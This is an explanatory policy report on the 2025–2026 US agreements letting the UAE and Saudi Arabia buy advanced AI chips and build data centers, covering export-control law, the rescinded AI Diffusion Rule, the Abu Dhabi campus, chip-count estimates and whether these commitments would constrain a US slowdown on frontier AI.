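# US–Gulf AI chip and data-center agreements, and whether they would constrain an American slowdown

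## How Gulf access to AI chips came to depend on Washington

The US–Gulf AI agreements are understandings reached in 2025, in which the United States said it would let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia buy advanced AI chips in large numbers and build the data centers to house them. The US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership came during President Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May, and the Saudi understanding followed in November. Both states can afford such projects, but they need American permission because American export law covers the best AI chips wherever they are made, and since 2023 it has required a licence for sales to the Gulf.

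### Chips, megawatts and licences

An AI chip is a processor, such as those in Nvidia's Blackwell series, that companies use to build AI models by having them learn from data, which is called training, and then to run them for users. A large model needs thousands of these chips working together in a data center. The capacity they supply is usually called compute.

The industry often measures computing capacity in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts) of electric power, because the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation think tank, roughly estimated that the 5 GW campus planned for Abu Dhabi could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy*. That is two kilowatts per chip, presumably including cooling and other equipment. A power figure gives only the maximum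 number of chips a site could run, and a developer can announce five gigawatts years before anyone has licensed or shipped the chips.

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but most are made in Taiwan, so a chip bound for Abu Dhabi may never enter the United States. American export controls still apply to it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the president to regulate exports and requires him to do so mainly through the Commerce Department, according to Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls. It keeps a list of controlled items and can require an export licence, which is permission to export a particular item to a particular recipient. The power also covers reexports from one foreign country to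 another and transfers within a country, so a buyer in Dubai may need BIS's permission to resell controlled chips to a neighbour.

US controls apply to chips made abroad through a foreign direct product rule. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* describes one version as extending the controls to certain foreign-made items that derive from US technology. The rule applies broadly because advanced chip factories rely on American design software and machinery. BIS rewrote much of its chip policy in November 2026, but it kept the worldwide reach of the version that covers advanced computing chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

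### From controls on China to licences for the Gulf

The original US controls were aimed at China rather than the Gulf. On October 7, 2022, BIS restricted exports of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them, to limit what China could buy or produce. A year later it closed loopholes in those controls with a package that took effect on November 17, 2023. The package also extended the controls to more countries and more chips, as the title of Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* indicates.

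BIS widened the chip licence requirement by applying it to destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5, lettered country groups it already used for other purposes. China is in D:5, the group for countries under a US arms embargo. The UAE was in D:4, which concerns missile technology, until BIS removed it through a rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). Saudi Arabia also needed licences. By 2026 the requirement covered roughly 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

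Washington worried about diversion in the Gulf, the export-control term for goods ending up with someone other than the buyer the government approved. The UAE and China are close economic partners and maintain military ties. In Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*, RAND adviser Jimmy Goodrich said the Gulf states would always be "hedging their bets and not picking a side".

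David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued in May 2025 that a security agreement with inspections would deal with smuggling, because AI hardware is bulky and "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase". Inspectors can check whether the racks are still in a data center, but a Chinese company can also rent time on chips in Abu Dhabi over the internet, without the hardware ever moving. BIS had once advised that supplying computing capacity fell outside its rules because the supplier ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The status of this kind of remote access remained unsettled until BIS wrote a rule on it in November 2026. The Chip Security Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in the House in May 2025, would require chips to report their location. This would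 help detect stolen chips but not remote use by a Chinese renter, since rented chips stay where they are.

Under President Joe Biden, Gulf buyers needed case-by-case approval from officials who worried about where the chips would end up and who would use them. The administration created the Data Center Validated End-User programme, which let BIS approve a data center operator in advance if it met strict compliance conditions. The programme seems to have done little for the Gulf. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined four of the largest US–Gulf AI projects and found no public report that any of them had received this designation.

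### The Microsoft–G42 deal

In 2024, a route to American chips opened through an American company, Microsoft. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company aligned with the UAE government, is now building the UAE–US campus. Its past ties to Chinese firms, including Huawei, made it an awkward customer for American chips. That April, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform and to move important parts of its infrastructure there.

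The Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement governs the partnership between Microsoft and G42. Despite its name, it is a binding contract between the two companies, though both governments took part in the negotiations. The companies agreed to obey US export law, raise security standards and guard against diversion of Microsoft's technology. A joint compliance committee is supposed to meet every quarter. If G42 breaches the contract, Microsoft can seek financial penalties and take the dispute to arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts.

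The companies have not released the contract's text, so outsiders know about the safeguards only from press reports and Microsoft's statements. Microsoft said that G42 would check its customers' identities to exclude Chinese entities. It also said that it had considered a "vault-within-a-vault" arrangement to protect the most advanced chips and the weights of AI models (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would want to copy). Chavez recounts that G42 went further than the contract required by removing Huawei equipment and selling its holdings in various Chinese technology companies.

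In September 2024, five months after the announcement, the US government approved exports of advanced AI chips to a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE, with restrictions on who could use them. The delay suggests that licensing was slow at the time, since both governments had helped shape the deal, but one case cannot show how long a typical applicant waited. The approval appears to cover only the Azure systems that Microsoft runs inside G42's data centers, not G42's other AI projects.

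Most of the commitments came from G42, which made promises to Microsoft and gave up its Chinese partners with Washington's reaction in mind. In return, the US government conditionally approved one operator's facility but did not pledge future supply. A Gulf government that wanted hundreds of thousands of chips would need a larger and more dependable commitment.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its end

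In January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for low-risk transactions and trusted partners. It also added a new control on the weights of the most advanced AI models. It sorted countries into three tiers by perceived risk and placed Saudi Arabia and the UAE in the second, along with Switzerland, India and Israel. Countries in that tier would have faced a cap on the number of chips they could import.

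Case-by-case licensing was slow and uncertain, but a Gulf buyer that satisfied BIS could in principle keep applying for more chips. A ceiling would have limited even a fully compliant buyer, which G42 had just worked to become.

American companies disliked the rule at least as much. Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called it a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret", and the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, tried in February to persuade Trump not to carry it out. Microsoft also lobbied against it. The rule had taken effect on January 13, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until May 15.

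On May 13, 2025, two days before companies would have had to start complying, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Trump was touring the Gulf that week, and on May 15 the Commerce Department announced the framework with the UAE.

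The end of the AI Diffusion Rule removed the ceiling on chip sales to the Gulf states, but they still could not buy freely. Older controls on chips for China, Russia and "certain Middle Eastern countries" remained in force, as Morrison Foerster's client alert *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted. While Trump and American executives were announcing deals in the region, a Commerce official told Axios that the department would have to approve them.

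In May 2025, BIS issued a press release on rescinding the Diffusion Rule and instructed its enforcement staff not to apply it, but the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. The web version of the press release "announced" a rescission, while the PDF "initiated" one. A year later, GAO found that the rule was still legally in effect and that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule from the Code only on November 19, 2026, eighteen months after telling its staff not to apply it.

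An American administration effectively ended a worldwide system of chip controls in an afternoon. The Gulf states benefited, but through a policy change at one agency, which gave them a better chance of getting licenses rather than a right to chips.

### What each side wants

The Gulf governments are betting on compute to support their economies after oil. They aim to be "the third leg of the stool" in AI, after the United States and China, according to Axios' interview with Goodrich. Goodrich thinks they see AI as central to their economic survival, because oil gives them less influence as the world burns less carbon. Their location is also an advantage, since nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 km of the UAE, close enough for a data center there to respond to users without much delay.

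In May 2025, Saudi Arabia launched Humain, a company created for this purpose. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns it, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it. Both governments want to own and host the infrastructure rather than just rent it, but in many of the projects American firms would still run the cloud systems and supply the chips. Chavez calls this arrangement hybrid sovereignty.

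Washington's first aim is to have the Gulf build on American technology rather than Huawei's. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, spoke of locking in "the American tech stack in the region", by which he meant chips, cloud services and models. American companies get a large export market, and the US AI industry gets access to Gulf investment. Chavez adds that security conditions built into the data centers could also give the United States a say in how other countries govern AI.

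Some in Washington doubted that these gains justified the agreements. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, and seven colleagues wrote to the administration asking for guardrails on human rights and on the resale of technology to Russia and China. Goodrich objected that Gulf subsidies might draw data centers away from the United States, and he asked how much control Americans would have over computers "sitting thousands of miles away in the desert". He was asking about American leverage over the Gulf, but the agreements also raise the question of how much leverage the Gulf might gain over American policy.

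By July 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had allowed approved buyers in the UAE to receive advanced chips without a licence for each export, though it can end this arrangement by changing its rules. The current administration or a later one might decide on a slowdown, meaning a deliberate government limit on the pace of frontier AI, whether on training, release, data centers or chip supply. Some of those limits would leave the Gulf's data centers half empty. The UAE and Saudi Arabia could then accuse the United States of breaking its word, and an administration that foresaw this might decide against a slowdown.

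## What the United States and the UAE promised each other

If the UAE ever accuses the United States of breaking its word over AI chips, the dispute will be about what American officials promised in May 2025 and over the following year. At first they promised little in public. The governments' joint text is about 160 words long and contains no chip numbers. The more specific terms come from a White House fact sheet, officials' remarks, and unnamed people who described a draft to reporters.

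### The published promises

The main promises appear in four documents. The joint text, the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is four short paragraphs long, and the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) published it in identical words on May 16. Commerce's longer press release about the campus, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), contains promises about security and about who would run the data centers. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), lists further Emirati promises. On May 28 the UAE's ambassador in Washington described the security arrangements in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025).

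| Who promised | What they promised, with the verb | Number or date | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "will facilitate" deeper technology cooperation, including the launch of a data center | 1 GW, within a planned 5 GW | US Department of Commerce, joint text |
| Both governments | "will work together" to make it easier for UAE funds to invest in the US | None | US Department of Commerce, joint text |
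| Both governments | "will establish" a working group | Within 30 days | US Department of Commerce, joint text |
| UAE | "is committed to" safeguarding AI technology and preventing diversion | None | US Department of Commerce, press release |
| Both governments | "will work together" on checking the identity of customers | None | US Department of Commerce, press release |
| US commerce secretary, speaking of American companies | "will operate" the data centers in the UAE | None | US Department of Commerce, press release |
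| UAE | "committing to invest in, build, or finance" data centers in the US | At least as large and powerful as those in the UAE | White House |
| UAE | commitments "to further align" its national security regulations with American ones | None | White House |
| UAE, for its approved organisations | "will adhere to" security protocols, with audits | None | Al Otaiba |

The main American commitment is that the United States "will facilitate" "deeper technology cooperation", a vague phrase that the text illustrates with the 1 GW data center. A government can facilitate cooperation without approving any particular shipment of chips. An Emirati official could still fairly take the sentence to mean that licences would follow, because an AI data center is of little use without licensed chips. But the sentence gives no quantity, schedule or end date, so almost any rate of licensing would be compatible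 with it.

The United States committed itself to even less on the other four gigawatts. The joint text describes the 5 GW cluster only as "planned", and Washington said it would facilitate the launch of only the 1 GW data center. If a president let that data center open and then stopped approving chips for the rest, Abu Dhabi would be badly disappointed, but the president could cite the text to defend the decision.

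He could also point to the joint text's security condition, which says the project will go ahead "while meeting robust US security standards". Because the standards are American, the United States can presumably tighten them without the UAE's consent. The text has no procedure for settling a dispute over whether a site meets them.

The stated purpose of the campus also gives Washington some room to limit training. The joint text mentions "regional computation demand", and Commerce's press release describes American cloud companies serving customers across the region and the Global South. Neither document mentions training frontier models. A later administration that limited training but let the data centers keep answering users' requests could argue that it had respected the purpose both governments published.

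The joint text's only deadline, 30 days after the announcement, concerned the working group and passed in mid-June 2025. The group held its first interagency meeting on March 26, 2026, more than nine months late, though officials may have formally set it up earlier. Emirati officials continued to praise the partnership in public. This is weak evidence of how Abu Dhabi would react to a slowdown, because a missed procedural date matters much less than a halt in chip supply, but it does suggest that the partners read the text loosely while relations were good.

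### The unpublished terms and the 500,000 chips

According to the White House fact sheet, the two countries "signed an AI agreement" on the day of Trump's visit that includes Emirati promises about American data centers and national security regulations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick likewise said that "the agreement" contained strong security guarantees. The four-paragraph joint text contains none of these promises or guarantees, and it has no signatures.

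The simplest explanation is that officials signed a longer document and kept it private. Or the White House may have been summarising promises from letters or talks and calling them an agreement. Neither government appears to have released a fuller text, so outsiders cannot check what the United States promised in return. This matters to the argument about broken commitments because other governments can only judge a breach against terms they have seen. The Emiratis may know of promises that would make an American reversal look much worse to them than to a third country that has seen only the public record.

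Chip numbers became public only through leaks. On May 13, two days before the announcement, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a deal to let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year until 2027 (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025, *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*). One-fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centers in the country. Bloomberg's sources stressed that the terms could change.

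Reuters published a similar account on May 15, carried by Malay Mail (2025). Its two sources said the arrangement would last at least through 2027 and perhaps until 2030. One of them added that opposition inside the US government had grown over the previous day. Reuters noted in *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, carried by KSL, that the White House and Commerce statements at the time of the announcement "made no mention" of giving the UAE greater access to advanced chips.

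Even in the draft, the figure of 500,000 chips was imprecise. According to one of Reuters' sources, a working group would decide later what counted as an advanced chip and what security rules would apply. Nvidia was due to follow its current Blackwell chips with the more powerful Rubin, so a fixed number of chips would have meant more computing power with each new generation. Bloomberg's sources estimated that G42's share over the life of the deal would equal 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip. If G42 bought 100,000 chips a year for three years, each would be worth between three and five H100s. That share was around four times what G42 could have bought under the AI Diffusion Rule, which explains the Emiratis' enthusiasm for the draft and some Washington officials' reservations about it.

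The draft also described what the UAE would be *allowed* to import, which sets an upper limit but obliges nobody to sell anything. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, nonetheless described the 500,000 that same month as a "guaranteed" import quota. The New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank, was more careful and still called the arrangement a preliminary agreement in January 2026. An unnamed person familiar with the UAE's plans went further than any quota, telling Combs, in *UAE chip deal*, that approved Emirati entities "will have access to the chips they need".

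No official American document from May 2025 supports the figure of half a million chips a year. If a slowdown stopped chip exports, a claim that the United States had broken a promise of that many chips would rest on a draft that its own sources described as unfinished. Emirati negotiators may still remember the figure as a promise, and that could shape how they react.

### The campus and Stargate UAE

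The UAE–US AI Campus is a planned 5 GW data-center development on a 10-square-mile (26 km²) site in Abu Dhabi, to be powered by nuclear, solar and gas plants. Stargate UAE, which many reports confuse with the whole campus, is the 1 GW cluster that forms its first phase. Only the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE has a near-term opening date, in 2026, and it amounts to 4% of the 5 GW that officials cite.

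Even the ambassador's office seems to have wavered over which project the governments had agreed on. In one version of his May 28 statement, Al Otaiba calls the 5 GW campus the "first mover" under the partnership, while in the other, which is nearly identical, he uses the term for the 1 GW Stargate UAE. If the partnership covers only Stargate UAE, stopping work at 1 GW would leave nothing undone, but an Emirati could cite the 5 GW version to argue that four-fifths of the project was missing.

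G42 leads both projects. Its data center company, Khazna, is developing Stargate UAE with five foreign partners, according to Kamel in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*: OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle, Nvidia, the network equipment maker Cisco, and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank. The Abu Dhabi project takes its name from Stargate, the joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank that builds AI data centers in the United States. Nvidia's role is the clearest, since the plans call for its GB300 servers. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said that the cluster would let every UAE government agency and commercial institution connect its data to the most advanced AI models.

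A slowdown that cut off the campus would take capacity from American firms as well as from G42. Commerce's press release describes the campus's computing as "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are companies, such as Microsoft, that run very large cloud data centers. In the leaked draft, too, American companies would have received four-fifths of the chips. These companies could lobby against such a slowdown in Washington without help from Abu Dhabi.

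Reuters put the cost of Stargate UAE's full gigawatt at $30 billion in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, published in The Straits Times. The developers do not seem to have published what they have spent so far. By December 2025, more than 5,000 workers were on the site and had poured over 100,000 cubic metres of concrete for the first 200 MW. G42 had said in October 2025 that it expected to finish the whole gigawatt in three years, which would be late 2028.

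Chip deliveries lagged behind construction. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, said in December 2025 that the UAE had a "couple of thousand" chips. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* records that by May 2026, a year after the announcement, Al Otaiba had confirmed that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived and more were on the way, but it gives no quantity. The leaked draft would have let the UAE import its first 500,000 chips in 2025.

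As of December 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that the first 200 MW is in service. The partners said in May 2025 that it would open in 2026, and Al Mubarak later narrowed this to the third quarter. In September 2026, Reuters reported that it was still due to open later that year, and OpenAI reported only "good progress". In October, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described it as almost finished and quoted an executive of a state AI company who said that work had never stopped. It therefore seems to have missed the third quarter. At the end of October, Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, found the project's progress unclear and everything beyond the first phase still only planned.

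In a mid-2026 article, the UAE Embassy put the capacity coming online that year at 500 MW, while the developers and Reuters expected 200 MW. The embassy may have counted other buildings on the campus, but it doesn't explain its figure. Until it does, the developers' figure is safer to use.

The layout of the larger campus is now uncertain too. In September 2026, Reuters' sources said the UAE would probably spread the remaining data centers across several locations because of the Iran war. They expected the first phase to go ahead with some extra protection. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it was continuously reviewing the project's specifics. If the UAE is redesigning the campus, it can hardly hold Washington to the exact plan of May 2025.

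### How many chips the power would support

A power figure can be turned into an approximate number of chips by dividing it by the power each chip needs. For Stargate UAE, The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* gives an estimate from the market research firm TrendForce. It put the consumption of a GB300 server, which holds 72 chips, at about 140 kilowatts. The calculation for the first phase is then:

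- 200,000 kW ÷ 140 kW per server ≈ 1,430 servers
- 1,430 servers × 72 chips ≈ 103,000 chips

The common figure of 100,000 chips for the first phase is based on 1.94 kW per chip, including its share of the rest of the server. At that rate, the full 1 GW of Stargate UAE would support about 514,000 chips, and the 5 GW campus about 2.6 million.

The campus figure is within about 3% of Lennart Heim's 2.5 million, but this slightly overstates how well the two estimates agree, because Heim counted a different Blackwell chip and TrendForce's 140 kW covers only the server. The developers have not said whether their 200 MW covers only the servers or the whole site. If it covers the whole site, and cooling and other equipment take, say, a quarter of it, the first phase would hold about 77,000 chips.

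If all the chips were GB300s, the leaked quota of half a million a year would have needed about 970 MW, so each year's imports would have filled another Stargate UAE. G42's 100,000 chips a year would have needed about 194 MW, almost exactly the first phase. Three years of imports would have filled a little under 3 GW, and imports through 2030 would have been more than enough for the whole campus. The draft and the campus evidently belonged to the same plan, or at least to plans of the same size. A promise to help create a 5 GW campus therefore implies millions of chips, even if the word "chip" never appears in it.

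Actual permissions have been much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, as Kamel reported. Those would draw about 68 MW, or a third of the first phase's capacity. Chips that American companies bring in for their own use could fill the rest.

### What the UAE offered in return

The UAE made the firmest promise in any of the official documents. According to the White House, it committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and as powerful as its own. Outsiders could in principle check whether the UAE has put money behind a gigawatt in the United States for every gigawatt in Abu Dhabi.

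The UAE's promise on American data centers would be hard to enforce. Reuters' sources had described a stricter draft, in which G42 would have to build a similar American facility for each one it built at home. In the White House version, the UAE can meet the promise by financing someone else's project, and there is no deadline. The fact sheet also doesn't specify how to count a data center in which an Emirati fund owns a small stake. The embassy says that Core42, G42's cloud division, is tripling its data center capacity in the United States, but doesn't give the megawatts. It also mentions Emirati investment in the American AI companies Anthropic and xAI, though buying shares in a company that uses data centers is different from building one.

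The White House tied the AI agreement to a much larger Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion over ten years. The UAE made that pledge in March 2025, when Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, its national security adviser and G42's chairman, was in Washington pressing for easier access to Nvidia's chips. Hawkins and colleagues reported that the pledge had helped his case. It is 40 times Emirati direct investment in the United States in 2023, which was $35 billion according to the same White House fact sheet. It seems wiser to treat the $1.4 trillion as an ambition than as a sum the United States can count on.

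The UAE could keep its promise to match the data centers for far less than the total it pledged. If American sites cost about as much as Stargate UAE, at $30 billion per gigawatt, matching the entire campus would cost $150 billion, roughly a tenth of the pledge. American construction may well cost more, but even at twice the price, the UAE would spend only about a fifth of the pledge.

These promises give the United States something to lose in a slowdown, since the UAE could hold back investment if its chips stopped arriving. But if Emirati investment in American data centers falls behind schedule, an American president can cite that delay when the UAE complains about chips. If a slowdown also limited data centers inside the United States, the American government could be preventing the UAE from keeping its side of the bargain.

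The UAE did get a promise of help with investing. Washington reviews foreign investments for security risks, and in the joint text both governments promised to make the process "more efficient" for Emirati funds. The United States gives up little by this and could keep the promise under almost any limit on AI.

The Emirati commitments on China are broader and less clearly defined. Reuters described the UAE as having agreed to cut AI ties with China in return for American technology, but the published wording covers only regulations and the prevention of diversion. In May 2025 Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were still operating in the country, and Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, thought the agreement let the UAE draw closer to American technology while preserving its trade with China. A year later Al Otaiba said, "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying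 away." He was responding to a suspicion that many in Washington still held. If the UAE has given up its Chinese alternatives, it is more dependent on American supply, so an interruption would do it more harm and draw stronger complaints.

### The Regulated Technology Environment and Pax Silica

The UAE offered a security regime called the Regulated Technology Environment to reassure officials who worried about diversion. According to Al Otaiba, approved Emirati organisations that acquire controlled American technology must follow strict physical security and cybersecurity rules. Outside firms check compliance, auditors visit regularly, and both governments take part in oversight.

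G42 built the first such environment. Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement* adds that the environment's requirements include NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that American federal agencies use. The newsletter prepares its articles with the help of AI, so this detail deserves some caution, but it is plausible because American officials can more easily assess a foreign site that follows standards they already know.

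G42 has also been working on a "common operating picture", a system meant to show American partners what the chips in its clusters are doing. According to the UAE's embassy, it uses cryptography to track every workload and every token (the small unit of text that a language model reads and writes), and automated checks continuously verify that only authorised users have access. If it works, the system would reduce the problem of Chinese customers renting the chips remotely. It would not eliminate the problem, because cryptographic records can show which account ran a job, but somebody still has to find out who is behind the account.

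The embassy wrote that G42 was "piloting" the system, but in spring 2026 the US State Department said only that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" it. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the system but called it "a voluntary framework". G42 could presumably drop it without breaking a formal promise, although the Commerce Department could respond by refusing licences.

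Such monitoring could also matter for a slowdown, because records of what a cluster is running might show whether it is training a large model or only serving users. An administration that wanted to limit training abroad without shutting down Gulf data centers would need this kind of information, and G42 has already offered to collect some of it.

The security work connects with Pax Silica, a wider State Department initiative that brings partner countries together on the supply of AI technology, computing and critical minerals. The UAE signed the Pax Silica Declaration on January 14, 2026, joining countries such as Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Middle East AI News reports that the two governments have discussed using G42's security environment as a model across the initiative. At a summit in June, the UAE expressed its "unwavering commitment" to Pax Silica, according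 to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit*.

The UAE gained standing from membership, but apparently no promise of chips. Its membership may affect a slowdown mainly because other members, which also depend on American AI technology, would notice if Washington cut off a fellow member that had followed the security rules.

### The "ironclad" commitments of 2026

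The strongest American promise came in March 2026, ten months after the announcement in Abu Dhabi. Helberg told an audience in Washington that the partnership had called for a working group, and that the group's work was "even more meaningful" in light of current events, as The National (2026) reported. The war with Iran had begun the month before. Helberg and the UAE's investment minister, Mohamed Al Suwaidi, chaired the group's meeting that Thursday, March 26. Officials came from the Departments of State, Commerce, Energy, War and Treasury and from the White House science office. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told the delegates that Congress valued the partnership.

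The State Department then issued a statement in which, according to Middle East AI News' summary, the United States stressed that its commitments under the agreement were "ironclad". In the text quoted by Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), the United States reiterated its commitment to the agreement, including "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance".

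This goes well beyond "will facilitate". American officials now treated access to chips as part of their agreement with the UAE, although the joint text of May 2025 does not use the word. That supports the idea that a fuller agreement exists, or at least that both governments had come to understand the framework this way. A future Emirati complaint would be stronger if it relied on the March statement rather than on the framework or the leaked quota.

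The promise still commits the United States to little. "Continued" access could mean very few chips. Officials at the same meeting also discussed how to make licensing more predictable, which suggests that the UAE had not been getting its chips smoothly. American diplomats have long used the word "ironclad" to reassure allies, and here it came during a war, when Washington had every reason to sound firm.

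In the statement, Washington promised the UAE access as long as it could show that it was keeping the technology secure. If chips leaked to China, the United States could stop supplying them without breaking the statement's terms. In a slowdown, however, an American government would be withholding chips because of the dangers of AI itself, possibly from a partner that had passed every audit. The UAE could then say that it had met the only condition Washington had attached.

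## What Saudi Arabia and Humain were promised

Saudi Arabia would find it harder than the UAE to accuse the United States of breaking its word over chips. American officials do not seem to have told Riyadh that US commitments were "ironclad", and the two governments' public statements do not give the size of any Saudi data center. The large figures for Saudi projects come from Humain and its American suppliers, which appear to have installed only a small part of what they announced.

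### The Riyadh deals of May 2025

Trump's Gulf tour began in Riyadh, where Nvidia announced plans to supply Humain with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips over five years. The National reported in October 2026 that the companies had planned to start with 18,000 Blackwell chips and develop up to 500 MW of computing capacity. TrendForce's estimate for GB300 servers implies 1.94 kW per chip. At that rate, the first 18,000 chips would draw about 35 MW, or 7% of the 500 MW maximum.

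AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in AI chips, announced a similar plan with Humain for 500 MW over five years, costing up to $10 billion. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), said it and Humain would invest more than $5 billion in AI infrastructure and services in Saudi Arabia.

These were agreements between companies. Nvidia and AMD could agree to sell chips to Humain, but they needed export licences to deliver them and could not promise those licences on the Commerce Department's behalf. If BIS had refused the licences a week later, Humain would have had good reason to be angry, but it could not have cited a published government promise of chips.

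Trump's visit in May 2025 secured $600 billion in Saudi investment commitments, according to *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership*, a White House fact sheet from November 2025. Saudi officials could reasonably regard the chips as part of what they got in return.

### The partnership of November 2025

The two governments signed their own AI agreement six months later, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia and US say Strategic AI Partnership includes advanced semiconductor supply* (2025) dates the signing to Tuesday, November 18, while Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign 'Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership'* (2025) dates it to the next day.

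On the Wednesday, the State Department released a short media note, *Joint Statement* (2025), in which the two sides said the partnership "encompasses the supply of advanced semiconductors", along with AI applications, infrastructure, national capabilities and investment. The ministers also described a "long-term, comprehensive economic security partnership to deepen shared security commitments".

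The Saudi statement is more explicit about chips than the May 2025 joint text with the UAE, which does not mention them. The Saudi statement lists semiconductors first. It is vaguer in other respects. The UAE text says the United States "will facilitate" cooperation that includes a 1 GW data center, while the Saudi statement does not commit the United States to do anything and contains no number or deadline. It says the partnership "encompasses" chip supply, and Washington could keep supplying a few thousand chips a year without contradicting that description.

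The phrase about security is harder to interpret. It could refer to keeping chips away from China, or to the military relationship, since Trump and the crown prince signed a defence agreement during the same visit. If it refers to the military relationship, Saudi officials might take an interruption in chip supply as a sign that Washington's other commitments were weakening too. But the ministers did not make either kind of cooperation conditional on the other, so this reaction would be political and not based on the wording.

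The White House fact sheet uses stronger language than the joint statement. It describes a signed memorandum of understanding on AI as giving Saudi Arabia "access to world-leading American systems" and protecting US technology from foreign influence, without mentioning licences as a condition of that access. A Saudi official accusing a later administration of bad faith would probably quote this sentence about access rather than the joint statement.

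The memorandum is probably the same document as the Strategic AI Partnership, because the White House lists only one AI agreement from the visit. The fact sheet only describes it, and neither government appears to have published the text. A summary by the House Republican Policy Committee also mentions safeguards for American technology, but not what they require. The UAE's ambassador, by contrast, had said publicly that outside firms would audit Emirati data centers. If Washington said that Humain had failed to meet its security obligations, outsiders would have no published terms to check the claim against.

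Gulf governments cared more about how many chips they would be allotted than about the wording of the agreements. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, counted allotments for national technology companies among these governments' top concerns. The Commerce Department partly met that concern the same month in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, which authorised Humain and G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each.

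### From 600,000 units to 27,000

Humain announced plans that week that were far larger than its authorisation. It planned to deploy up to 600,000 units of Nvidia's AI hardware over three years, apparently some of them in US data centers. It also agreed to develop a 500 MW data center in Saudi Arabia with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. AWS planned to install up to 150,000 AI chips at a site in Riyadh.

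Eleven months later, at a conference in Berlin, Humain and Nvidia presented a plan with delivery dates. It covers about 27,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells, and up to 84 MW. The National gives the stages:

- 14 MW of Blackwell systems, or about 6,000 GPUs, for Humain's cloud service, starting in the fourth quarter of 2026
- 50 MW of the newer Vera Rubin systems for an unnamed American client, starting in June 2027
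- 20 MW of Vera Rubin systems for Humain's cloud service, starting in July or August 2027

The companies said the Vera Rubin stages still depended on final agreements, so five-sixths of the planned power and about 21,000 of the 27,000 GPUs are unsettled.

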